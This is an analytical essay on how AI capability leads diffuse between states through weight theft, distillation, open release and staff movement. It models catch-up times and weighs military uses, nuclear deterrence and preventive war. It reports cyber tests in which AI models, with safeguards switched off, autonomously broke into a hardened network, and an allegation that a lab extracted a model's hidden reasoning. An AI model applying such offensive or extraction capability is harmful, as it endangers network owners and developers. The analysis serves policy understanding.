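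If a state stole the leader's newest model once a year but could not improve it, its lag would grow from zero to twelve months between thefts, averaging six months. That is no better than what open models achieve now. A single theft is most valuable when the thief already has good engineers and steals the model just before a war or the arrival of a model that can do AI research.

The usual yardstick for defences against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as hacking, and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker that each should be able to stop:

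1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who attack when they see an opportunity;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies;
5. operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported a general belief that AI companies were at levels 2 to 3, and thought quick fixes were very unlikely to raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. Anthropic's policy was consistent with that rating, since the stricter security standard it adopted in May 2025 aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. The rating is well over a year old, and outsiders cannot easily update it because companies that described their defences in detail would help attackers. Better defences may have raised it, but the models have also become more worth stealing,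 and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI can provide some of the expertise a thief needs.

They infer that a huge lead in capability is unlikely as long as companies cannot keep out well-resourced states, because a rival that falls too far behind can always catch up by theft if it has the skill to use and improve what it steals. This is plausible while a model stays near the frontier for months. The inference is weaker if progress speeds up, because a stolen model would go out of date sooner, and weaker still if the advantage comes from the number of copies a state can run.

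The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies have not normally relied on stolen model weights. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to run thousands of false accounts to collect Claude's answers. Chinese intelligence agencies could still have stolen a model and kept it from the companies.

### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the same file that a thief would take. Recipients can train it further without the developer's knowledge, but they still need chips and rarely get the full training data or the methods used to build the model.

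Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back, because the developer controls only its own copy. It can delete its download page or change the licence for the next version, but people all over the world will already have the file. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for everyone.

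Open release gives rivals only limited help in catching the best model, because the leaders keep their best models closed. In late 2026 it mainly passes capability from the followers to everyone else, and some of that capability flows back to the United States. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the American laboratory Thinking Machines trained the base version of its model Inkling independently, then started teaching it from example answers, using synthetic data (text written by a model) from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot in Beijing. This was lawful, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their answers this way. If Moonshot had learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's skills may have reached Inkling through Kimi K2.5.

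Strong open models also make distillation harder to control. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers who can learn from the best open models no longer need access to Claude or GPT. An open model may also be a more convenient teacher, since developers can modify it freely. If followers lost access to American models, they would therefore still have a good teacher, though one some months behind the leader.

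Developers can limit a model's capabilities before they release it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. This is what one would expect if much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill. AISI still found the released model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on defended networks. To remove the remaining skill, the developer would probably have to make the model much less useful for ordinary tasks. Users can also try to restore what was removed with further training.

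### Papers, people and the knowledge that it works

Google's researchers gave rivals the basic design of every leading language model, the transformer, when they published the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A paper can reach a rival in a day, but it only describes a method. To build a working system, the rival still has to write the code, find the data, pay for the computing and work out all the small adjustments the paper left out. Leading companies have also become more secretive. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training method and the computing power used, partly because of competition.

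Researchers who change jobs can take with them much of what published papers omit. They have a sense of which experiments failed and which problems are worth attention, and this can save a new employer months of work. The new employer still needs enough computing power to use this knowledge. Meta had plenty of computing power when it set up a new laboratory in the middle of 2025 with researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even with these researchers and a great deal of money, Meta took about nine months to produce Muse Spark, a model that came within two months of the frontier. China would probably find it harder to recruit from the same companies, but employees can also pass on secrets without leaving their jobs. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly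 working for Chinese firms.

Rivals sometimes develop the leader's capabilities independently. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 look like an example. Laboratories that start from the same published research, buy similar chips and train on much of the same text tend to make the same discoveries. Better security cannot prevent this, so even a leader that keeps every secret can hold its lead for only a limited time.

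Rivals can also learn from a successful product which research to pursue. The standard example is Arbel and Tokson's account of o1, though OpenAI revealed slightly more than the fact that the model worked. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved when the model had longer to think. Suppose a rival had five promising ideas, each took two months to test, and only one worked. Testing them one after another would take six months on average. If the leader's announcement made clear which idea was right, the rival would need only two months, saving four without seeing the leader's code. It would still have to do the work that made the idea succeed.

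### How much do followers owe to the leader?

An American official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave figures, and both sides have reasons to favor their own account, since the official's supports tighter controls and the other flatters the developers.

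R1 is a good test of the two views because people have cited it both as proof of Chinese ingenuity and as proof of copying. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting o1 to reveal its hidden reasoning and training on it, as Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. But DeepSeek's paper on R1 also describes a sister model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any worked examples. DeepSeek trained it from its own base model, using only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, close to that of the first o1. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the base model's training text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have helped. Still, most of the gain came during the reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek did itself, and it later published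 the method for others to use.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026), written from inside the American company Zyphra, which also distils other models, similarly describes distilled data mostly as a way to get started. The data gives a model reasonable habits before reinforcement learning, which produces the big leaps in capability. If this is right, a company that only distilled would fall steadily behind. But Chinese companies now use Claude to write and grade practice tasks, so the leader's model is helping with the follower's reinforcement learning too.

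Distilled text also makes up little of a model's training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly to give it broad knowledge of language and the world, while the American agencies cite billions of tokens for all six companies together. But distilled text is more valuable than its volume suggests. Lambert argues that much of the daily work of improving a model now consists of producing good synthetic data, and a stronger model is an obvious source of it.

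The difference in computing power suggests some kind of borrowing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. Companies with so little computing power would probably be further behind if they had to discover everything themselves. Distillation is only one way they avoid this. They also read papers, watch which products succeed, and use methods and chips that have improved since the leader first reached the same level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a related argument by Brundage and Werner (2025) that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

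Two accounts differ on how much Chinese laboratories would suffer if they lost access to the leader's models altogether. Kevin Xu, who visited Chinese laboratories, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that some of them distil because they cannot get good training data at home. One team had tried Chinese data suppliers and considered it a waste of time because the quality was so poor. The Zyphra developer thinks this is not a fundamental obstacle, since China has plenty of experts who could write such data, and laboratories prefer models because experts are slow and expensive to manage. Xu's account implies that a cut-off would hurt until China's data industry developed, while the developer's implies that it would mostly raise costs. Neither implies that Chinese progress would stop.

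Distillation probably saves followers months of work on the later stages of training, which matters because the leader is only months ahead. The official's claim that it is the main reason for the narrower gap goes beyond the public evidence. The best test would be a skill that followers could not distil, and hacking comes closest because American companies guard it more carefully than most skills. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. By October Kimi K3.1 Pro had more than doubled the earlier model's score, even after Moonshot had removed the cyberattack material. Outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot had found a less guarded model to distil or had learned to train the skill without distillation.

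## How fast does diffusion close a lead?

If a laboratory that is six months ahead stopped work today, its rivals would probably need more than six months to catch up. They progress partly by copying the leader, and they would have less left to copy as the gap narrowed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a small mathematical model of this effect. Gan wanted to know how long two countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI, but the equations for leader and follower apply to any lead.

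### The model

Let the follower gain a fixed amount *a* each month from its own research. It also closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each month by learning from the leader, through whatever mix of distillation, theft, published ideas and new staff it can manage. Its monthly progress is therefore

a + δG

and if the leader advances by ν a month, the gap changes each month by

ν − a − δG

While the gap is small, a fast leader pulls away. But a wider gap gives the follower more to learn from, so the follower speeds up until it is moving as fast as the leader and the gap stops changing. Setting the last expression to zero gives the size at which the gap settles:

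G* = (ν − a)/δ

Both sides now move at speed ν, so the follower reaches each level G*/ν months after the leader. This lag equals (1 − a/ν)/δ. If the leader slows below *a*, G* is negative and the follower will eventually overtake the leader through its own research.

Now suppose the leader halts. The gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and if it was G₀ at the moment of the halt, then after *t* months it is

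G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which takes

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Diffusion only ever removes a share of what remains, so it could never close the gap by itself. The follower has to cover the last stretch through its own research, and if that is weak, the last stretch is slow.

### A worked example

With a = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, in arbitrary units of capability, the gap settles at (0.05 − 0.02)/0.1 = 0.3, which is a lag of six months. Each month the follower gains 0.02 from its own research and 0.03 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower's monthly gain falls from 0.05 towards 0.02 as the gap closes, and it catches up in about 9.2 months. Without diffusion after the halt, catching up would take 15 months.

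The next table keeps the follower as it is and makes the leader faster.

| Leader's speed (ν) | Settled gap | Lag in months | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 9.96 | 55.2 |

When the leader's speed rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the gap grows sixteenfold, but the lag rises only from 6 months to 9.6. The settled lag cannot exceed 1/δ, here ten months, however fast the leader moves, because a/ν can't fall below zero. The gap and the catch-up time have no upper limit, although the catch-up time grows slowly.

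A stable lag can therefore hide a gap that is getting much wider, and the lag can even shrink for a while as the gap grows. Suppose the leader's speed jumps overnight from 0.05 to 0.5. Over the next three months the gap grows from 0.3 to about 1.5, yet the lag falls from six months to just under three, because the wider gap pulls the follower quickly through levels that the leader crossed slowly. The lag climbs towards 9.6 months only later. Anyone who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up, so the shorter Chinese lags of mid-2026 do not prove that the difference in ability was shrinking.

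Arbel and Tokson measure leads in months, so their evidence doesn't show how large a gap those months create between the leader and its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage depends on the size of that gap.

### Gan's calibration

Gan's full version measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Under these assumptions, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month (δ) and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

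That 81% follows from the scenario's inputs, and Gan labels it "not directly measured". Both inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group put the American lead over China at about four to eight months and guessed that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The reasoning is also close to circular. AI Futures Project estimated a catch-up time longer than the lead because it believed that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan then works backwards from that estimate to infer how much of the progress comes from diffusion. The result is therefore not evidence that Chinese companies depend on distillation, and δ also covers every other form of diffusion.

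Small changes to the inputs also move the share a long way. In the simple version of the model, let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. For a follower that had been keeping pace, the catch-up time divided by the lag is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

and diffusion's share of progress is u/(1 + u). With a catch-up time of 12 months, a lead of four months implies a share of 94%, six months implies 80% and eight months implies 58%. Since only the ratio matters, a six-month lead that took nine months to close would also imply 58%.

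Diffusion's true share of the follower's progress may be lower than 81%. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace when the two have the same capability on the same date. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its pace, so 13% of the pace corresponds to 1.7% of the computing power. That looks too low for the leading Chinese companies. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power that GPT-5 took, which under Gan's rule would give about 30% of the leader's pace. In the nearest case that Gan works out, the follower, still six months behind, does its own research at 27% of the leader's pace. Diffusion then supplies 61% of its progress, and it catches a halted leader in 9.1 months instead of 12. The comparison is crude, since one training run is not a company's whole research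 budget, but it suggests that a follower would catch a halted leader in less than 12 months.

In Gan's other cases, a follower that stays six months behind entirely through its own research needs 6.0 months to catch a halted leader, and one with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4. A government that knows only that its rival is six months behind therefore cannot tell whether the rival would take four months or twelve to catch up after a halt.

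A follower that catches up may also not stay ahead. Once it passes the leader, it has nobody left to copy and must rely on its own research. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower overtakes it after 12. But once the leader restarts, it still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6.

### What the simple version leaves out

The simple version keeps *a* constant, but a follower's research should improve as its models do, because better models are better research assistants. In Gan's full version, research with a given amount of computing power is ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Computing power also doubles every six months. Suppose both countries agree to pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement. If it does so at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months,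 and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The gap is the same in each case, but the follower accumulates more chips while it waits.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability also falls each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Its author forecast a lower factor for the following year, about 20, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

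That range matters a lot to a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, the follower has to wait 25 months before it can train the leader's present model. If it falls twentyfold, the wait is about nine months, and if sixtyfold, less than seven. The lags that testers have measured for Chinese models are all far below 25 months, so either the requirement is falling much faster than threefold a year or the followers are getting a lot of other help. Both are probably true, and they overlap, since a small model that gained its ability through distillation would look like a gain in efficiency.

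Some followers can use the leader's ideas better than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale, so a follower short of chips would gain less from them than the leader did, even if it fully understood how they work. In Gan's terms, δ depends partly on the follower's computing power, so export controls on chips could slow both diffusion and the follower's own research.

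A more basic doubt concerns the assumption that twice the gap means twice the diffusion. Economists have argued over the same assumption in models of national productivity since 1966, when Nelson and Phelps proposed that a poorer country's productivity grows through its own efforts plus a share of its distance from the leader. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with an alternative, the logistic model, in which a leader's technology becomes harder to adopt the further away it is. If *g* is the follower's own growth rate and *c* the rate of diffusion, the two versions are:

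- Nelson–Phelps: growth = g + c(leader's level/follower's level − 1)
- logistic: growth = g + c(1 − follower's level/leader's level)

In the first version, diffusion grows without limit as the leader pulls away, so the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. In the second, diffusion adds at most *c* to the follower's growth rate, so the follower falls behind permanently if the leader's growth rate exceeds *g* + *c*.

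Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel let *c* depend on education and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind.

National productivity over 35 years is a distant analogy for AI models over months. Today's leading Chinese laboratories, with strong engineers and a lag of less than a year, look much more like the countries above the threshold. But the ceiling of 1/δ on the lag depends on the Nelson–Phelps form. If copying gets harder with distance, a leader that accelerated enough could escape its followers. The lag would shrink if faster research at the frontier also sped up copying. Gan also takes the growth of computing power as given, which rules out the economic feedback that Sytsma describes.

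### Secrecy

Suppose the leader delays releasing each new model by *h* months and the follower learns only from released ones. The follower's monthly progress is then a + δ(G − νh), and solving for the settled gap as before gives a lag exactly *h* months longer. In the worked example, a three-month delay would lengthen the real lag from six months to nine, but an index that covers only released models would still show six.

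Leading laboratories may be moving in this direction for safety reasons. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported worries inside both companies about their strongest systems. According to a summary in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026), the debate had extended to whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would end distillation of those models, but rivals could still catch up through theft, departing staff and independent discovery. Theft also does not fit the equations very well, because it would close most of the gap in a day rather than a share of it each month.

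Secrecy also takes time to have its full effect. Gan finds that halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, but that calculation keeps the starting gap fixed. In the worked example, halving δ immediately adds about two months to the 9.2-month catch-up time. If the leader keeps going, the gap slowly widens to its new resting size of 0.6, by which point the lag has doubled to 12 months and the catch-up time to about 18.

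Anthropic, which would benefit from the measures it proposes, argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls. In the worked example, δ would have to fall by half to produce a 12-month lag and by three quarters to produce a 24-month lag. Weakening the follower's own research would not be enough, because even a follower that did no research would settle only ten months behind.

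## What could a state do with a lead of a few months?

If a company trains a better model in January, its government still needs time to turn that model into a military advantage. To get a new missile, for example, engineers have to design it, a manufacturer has to set up a production line, and the armed forces have to test the missile, train crews and decide how to use it in battle. A rival six months behind may well have a similar model before the first missile is ready.

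In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon considers an AGI that has brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. People would still have to turn those ideas into factories and production processes, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms in war. The people involved want different things and withhold some of what they know, and Fearon argues that no machine can fully overcome these obstacles.

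Complex weapons take especially long. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Simple weapons are quicker, but even Ukraine, fighting for national survival, took about two years to go from having only small workshops making attack drones in 2022 to producing more than a million drones in 2024.

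AI would probably speed up the design of a weapon more than the building, testing and training that follow. If a weapon normally takes five years, two of them for design, a model that finished the design in a day would still leave three years of work. Simulations could replace some of the tests, and robots could do some of the building, but somebody would have to make the robots first.

Slow conversion delays the leader's advantage but does not necessarily remove it. If both countries need three years to turn a model into a weapon, the country with a six-month lead still gets the weapon six months before its rival. But over three years, differences in how well the two countries build and organise could easily matter more than that lead. A follower that needed only two years would get the weapon first. Fearon suggests that AGI's most important military effects may come from using it to make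 a country's defence industry far more efficient, which depends more on government and society than on AGI itself.

### Uses that need only software

Some uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, require no manufacturing. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. A better model could work through that backlog soon after it was ready, and rivals might not notice because nothing visible would change.

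Cyberattack may be the fastest use of a lead, since a model can carry out the attack as well as plan it. The best evidence comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm's help.

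| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

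AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which matters for ordinary users but not for a government that could persuade or order a developer to do the same. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The most serious limitation is that nobody was defending the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives an alert security team many chances to notice it and cut the attacker off. AISI has said that its earlier networks also lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that a model can find a way through a hardened network, but provide little evidence about whether it can stay hidden.

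Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. It defines a "Critical" model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is better evidence of the second ability.

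For a state with a short lead, the jump from no successes to complete success matters more than the five-hour record. If a rival state trailed by as much as open models do in cybersecurity, the leader could have about six months of reliably breaking into networks that the rival could not. It could also give its temporary lead lasting effects, without any new weapon, by planting hidden access during that period and using it years later, unless the victim found it.

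Defenders benefit from AI too. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). But a fix only helps once it is installed, and an organisation that runs a power station or a weapon may want to test it first. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

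A lead gives a state access to better-defended targets. It can attack poorly defended ones without frontier models. By late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes them as exploiting familiar weaknesses, partly with cheap open models.

### The race between attack and defence

A short lead is enough for a successful attack only if the attack is ready before the defence. Philosophers have expressed this in a simple model, which they built for conflicts between rival AI systems but which also works for states. Let *L* be the lead in months. Let *A* be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack after gaining a new capability, and *D* the time the follower needs to prepare a defence after gaining the same capability. The follower's defence is then ready *L* + *D* months after the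 leader gained the capability, so the attack succeeds if

A < L + D

If the attack takes less time to prepare than the defence, the leader can succeed with almost no lead. If it takes longer, the lead has to exceed the difference, *A* − *D*, so even a long lead is useless if the attack takes years longer.

The next table applies the model to a leader that is six months ahead. The preparation times are invented.

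| Attack | A | D | Lead needed | Result with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into ordinary company networks | 1 | 3 | almost none | succeeds |
| Disabling a well-defended military network | 8 | 4 | over 4 months | succeeds |
| Using a new weapon that needs new factories | 36 | 24 | over 12 months | fails |

The lead decides the outcome only for the military network. The attack is ready in month 8 and the defence in month 10. With a three-month lead, the defence would be ready in month 7 and the attack would fail.

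A follower can often start on its defence before it has the same AI, although the model assumes it cannot. A state needs no AI to disconnect important computers from the internet or to move its missile launchers more often. If it started as soon as it learned of the leader's breakthrough, it could protect the military network in four months, half the time the leader needs for the attack. It would lose this early start if the leader kept its new AI secret.

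The model also treats a successful attack as final, because its builders had in mind AI systems that could permanently disable one another. But countries are harder to disable. They can repair their networks, and some can retaliate with nuclear weapons they built decades ago.

### Fearon's nuclear argument

A nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which nobody can safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and about 7% of the US population. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it had another great power as an ally. A state leading in AI could have a far larger economy and far better drones than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to march on its capital.

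To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a disarming first strike, which destroys the rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. His main argument about the first strike is that the attacker could not be confident it would work. The attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. AGI could run simulations, but these would depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check, so a president could not rely on its estimate of the strike's chance of success.

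If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the total rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of retaliation. In reality the failures would not be independent, and a single software error could leave dozens of launchers intact. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that if even one submarine escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory.

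The defender also has many cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, choose routes at random, and rely more on printed codes and computers with no outside connection. Fearon mentions that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. Against a near-perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country or deliver them by underwater drone. None of this requires AGI, so the defender's lag in AI matters less here than elsewhere.

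Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Such claims deserve more caution now that AI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But Geist's claim may not depend on that hypothesis, and a faster algorithm would not supply missing information about where the submarines are.

Fearon makes the argument only for states with well-protected nuclear forces. A small arsenal, or one kept at a few known bases, would be easier to destroy. Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection unless an ally provides it. Even between nuclear powers, the weapons mainly protect vital interests, since few governments would risk their cities over a disputed island.

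Fearon concedes that in conventional war "time lags and speed of implementation could matter". If China were first to use AGI to improve its missile targeting, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by dispersing and hiding those forces, but only if it had time. Fearon adds that a state could gain a great advantage in conventional operations, at least for a while, if it alone could find every enemy intrusion and disable the enemy's command systems. A lead of a few months looks most dangerous in conventional war, because cyberattacks are quick to prepare and a military with missiles and ships already in place does not have to wait for new ones.

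### Replies to Fearon

An attacker may not need to find the submarines if it can stop the order to fire from reaching them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. Hackers might be able to break into the networks that connect a bunker to the weapons, even if the bunker is 700 metres underground and safe from better targeting.

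Fearon answers that nuclear command systems already have few outside connections and could have fewer, and that disabling them would be temporary unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. But isolation does not protect a system completely. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Fearon was also writing more than a year before the Zero Energy result, and models can now break into far better-defended networks than they could then. Still, a simulated company network is a poor stand-in for a nuclear command system, and the problem of confidence also applies to malware, because an attacker could not be sure that its code would work without setting it off.

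AI might also invent something nobody has thought of, such as a new way to detect submarines, and Winter-Levy accepts this possibility. Fearon replies that if people may assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. That is a fair complaint about how people argue, but it doesn't rule out such an invention. A better response is that most such inventions would still need equipment. A new submarine detector would probably require sensors across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Installing them would take years, and rivals could see it happening. An invention that needed only software would be more worrying.

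Winter-Levy worries that states may adopt countermeasures too late for them to work. A government may be slow for political or bureaucratic reasons even when the measures are simple. If AI improves faster than governments adapt, there could be periods in which one side's nuclear forces really are vulnerable. In the timing model, this is the case where *D* is large. But the attacker's bureaucracy may also slow it down. Before its rival caught up, the attacker would have to test its methods, change its doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without giving itself away.

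### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much longer lead in atomic weapons. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For just over four years, the United States could have used atomic bombs without any risk of nuclear retaliation.

The United States had the bomb for four years before it had anything close to the means to defeat the Soviet Union with it. For most of that time it had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counts two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. The military stored them in parts. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about thirty bombers could carry it. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial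 capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither bring about surrender by itself nor seriously hinder a Soviet advance into western Europe.

The American atomic monopoly probably made the United States and western Europe somewhat safer. It let the United States send most of its soldiers home after the war while western Europe relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion, although nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. It did not prevent communist rule in eastern Europe or the blockade of West Berlin, which lasted from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, but these could not carry atomic bombs.

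American leaders also held back for political reasons. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that they did not want to start another war or appear to be the aggressor.

Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. By that estimate, espionage cut the American lead from six or seven years to four. But the Soviet Union still had to find and process its own uranium, much as a state that stole a model's weights would still need chips.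 American intelligence also overestimated the lead. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the test would most likely come in mid-1953.

A six-month lead in AI might bring dominance even though four years of American nuclear monopoly did not, because AI differs from the bomb in three ways. Plutonium was scarce and each bomb took a great deal of work, whereas a developer can copy a finished model onto every suitable computer it owns within days. Unlike bombs, AI can also help to build better versions of itself. And a state could spend its lead quietly breaking into its rival's networks, without asking its public to accept a war, whereas the United States could not have used its bombs without the whole world knowing.

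The rival's position has also changed, making dominance harder. Before 1949, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if the United States attacked. Today the United States and China can each destroy the other's cities.

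## Do short leads make a preventive attack less likely?

A state that attacks a rival's AI programme accepts immediate harm to avoid being weaker later. If it would be weaker for only a few months, it has much less to gain from attacking. This reasoning is strong for the state that is behind, but a short lead can make the state that is ahead more likely to attack, because it may want to use its advantage before its rival catches up.

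### Why a declining state might fight

Wars between well-informed governments are puzzling. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than the result they expect from war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why states might fight anyway. They may misjudge each other, since each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Or they may see a deal that suits both but be unable to trust each other to keep it, because nobody enforces agreements between states. This inability to make binding promises is called a commitment problem.

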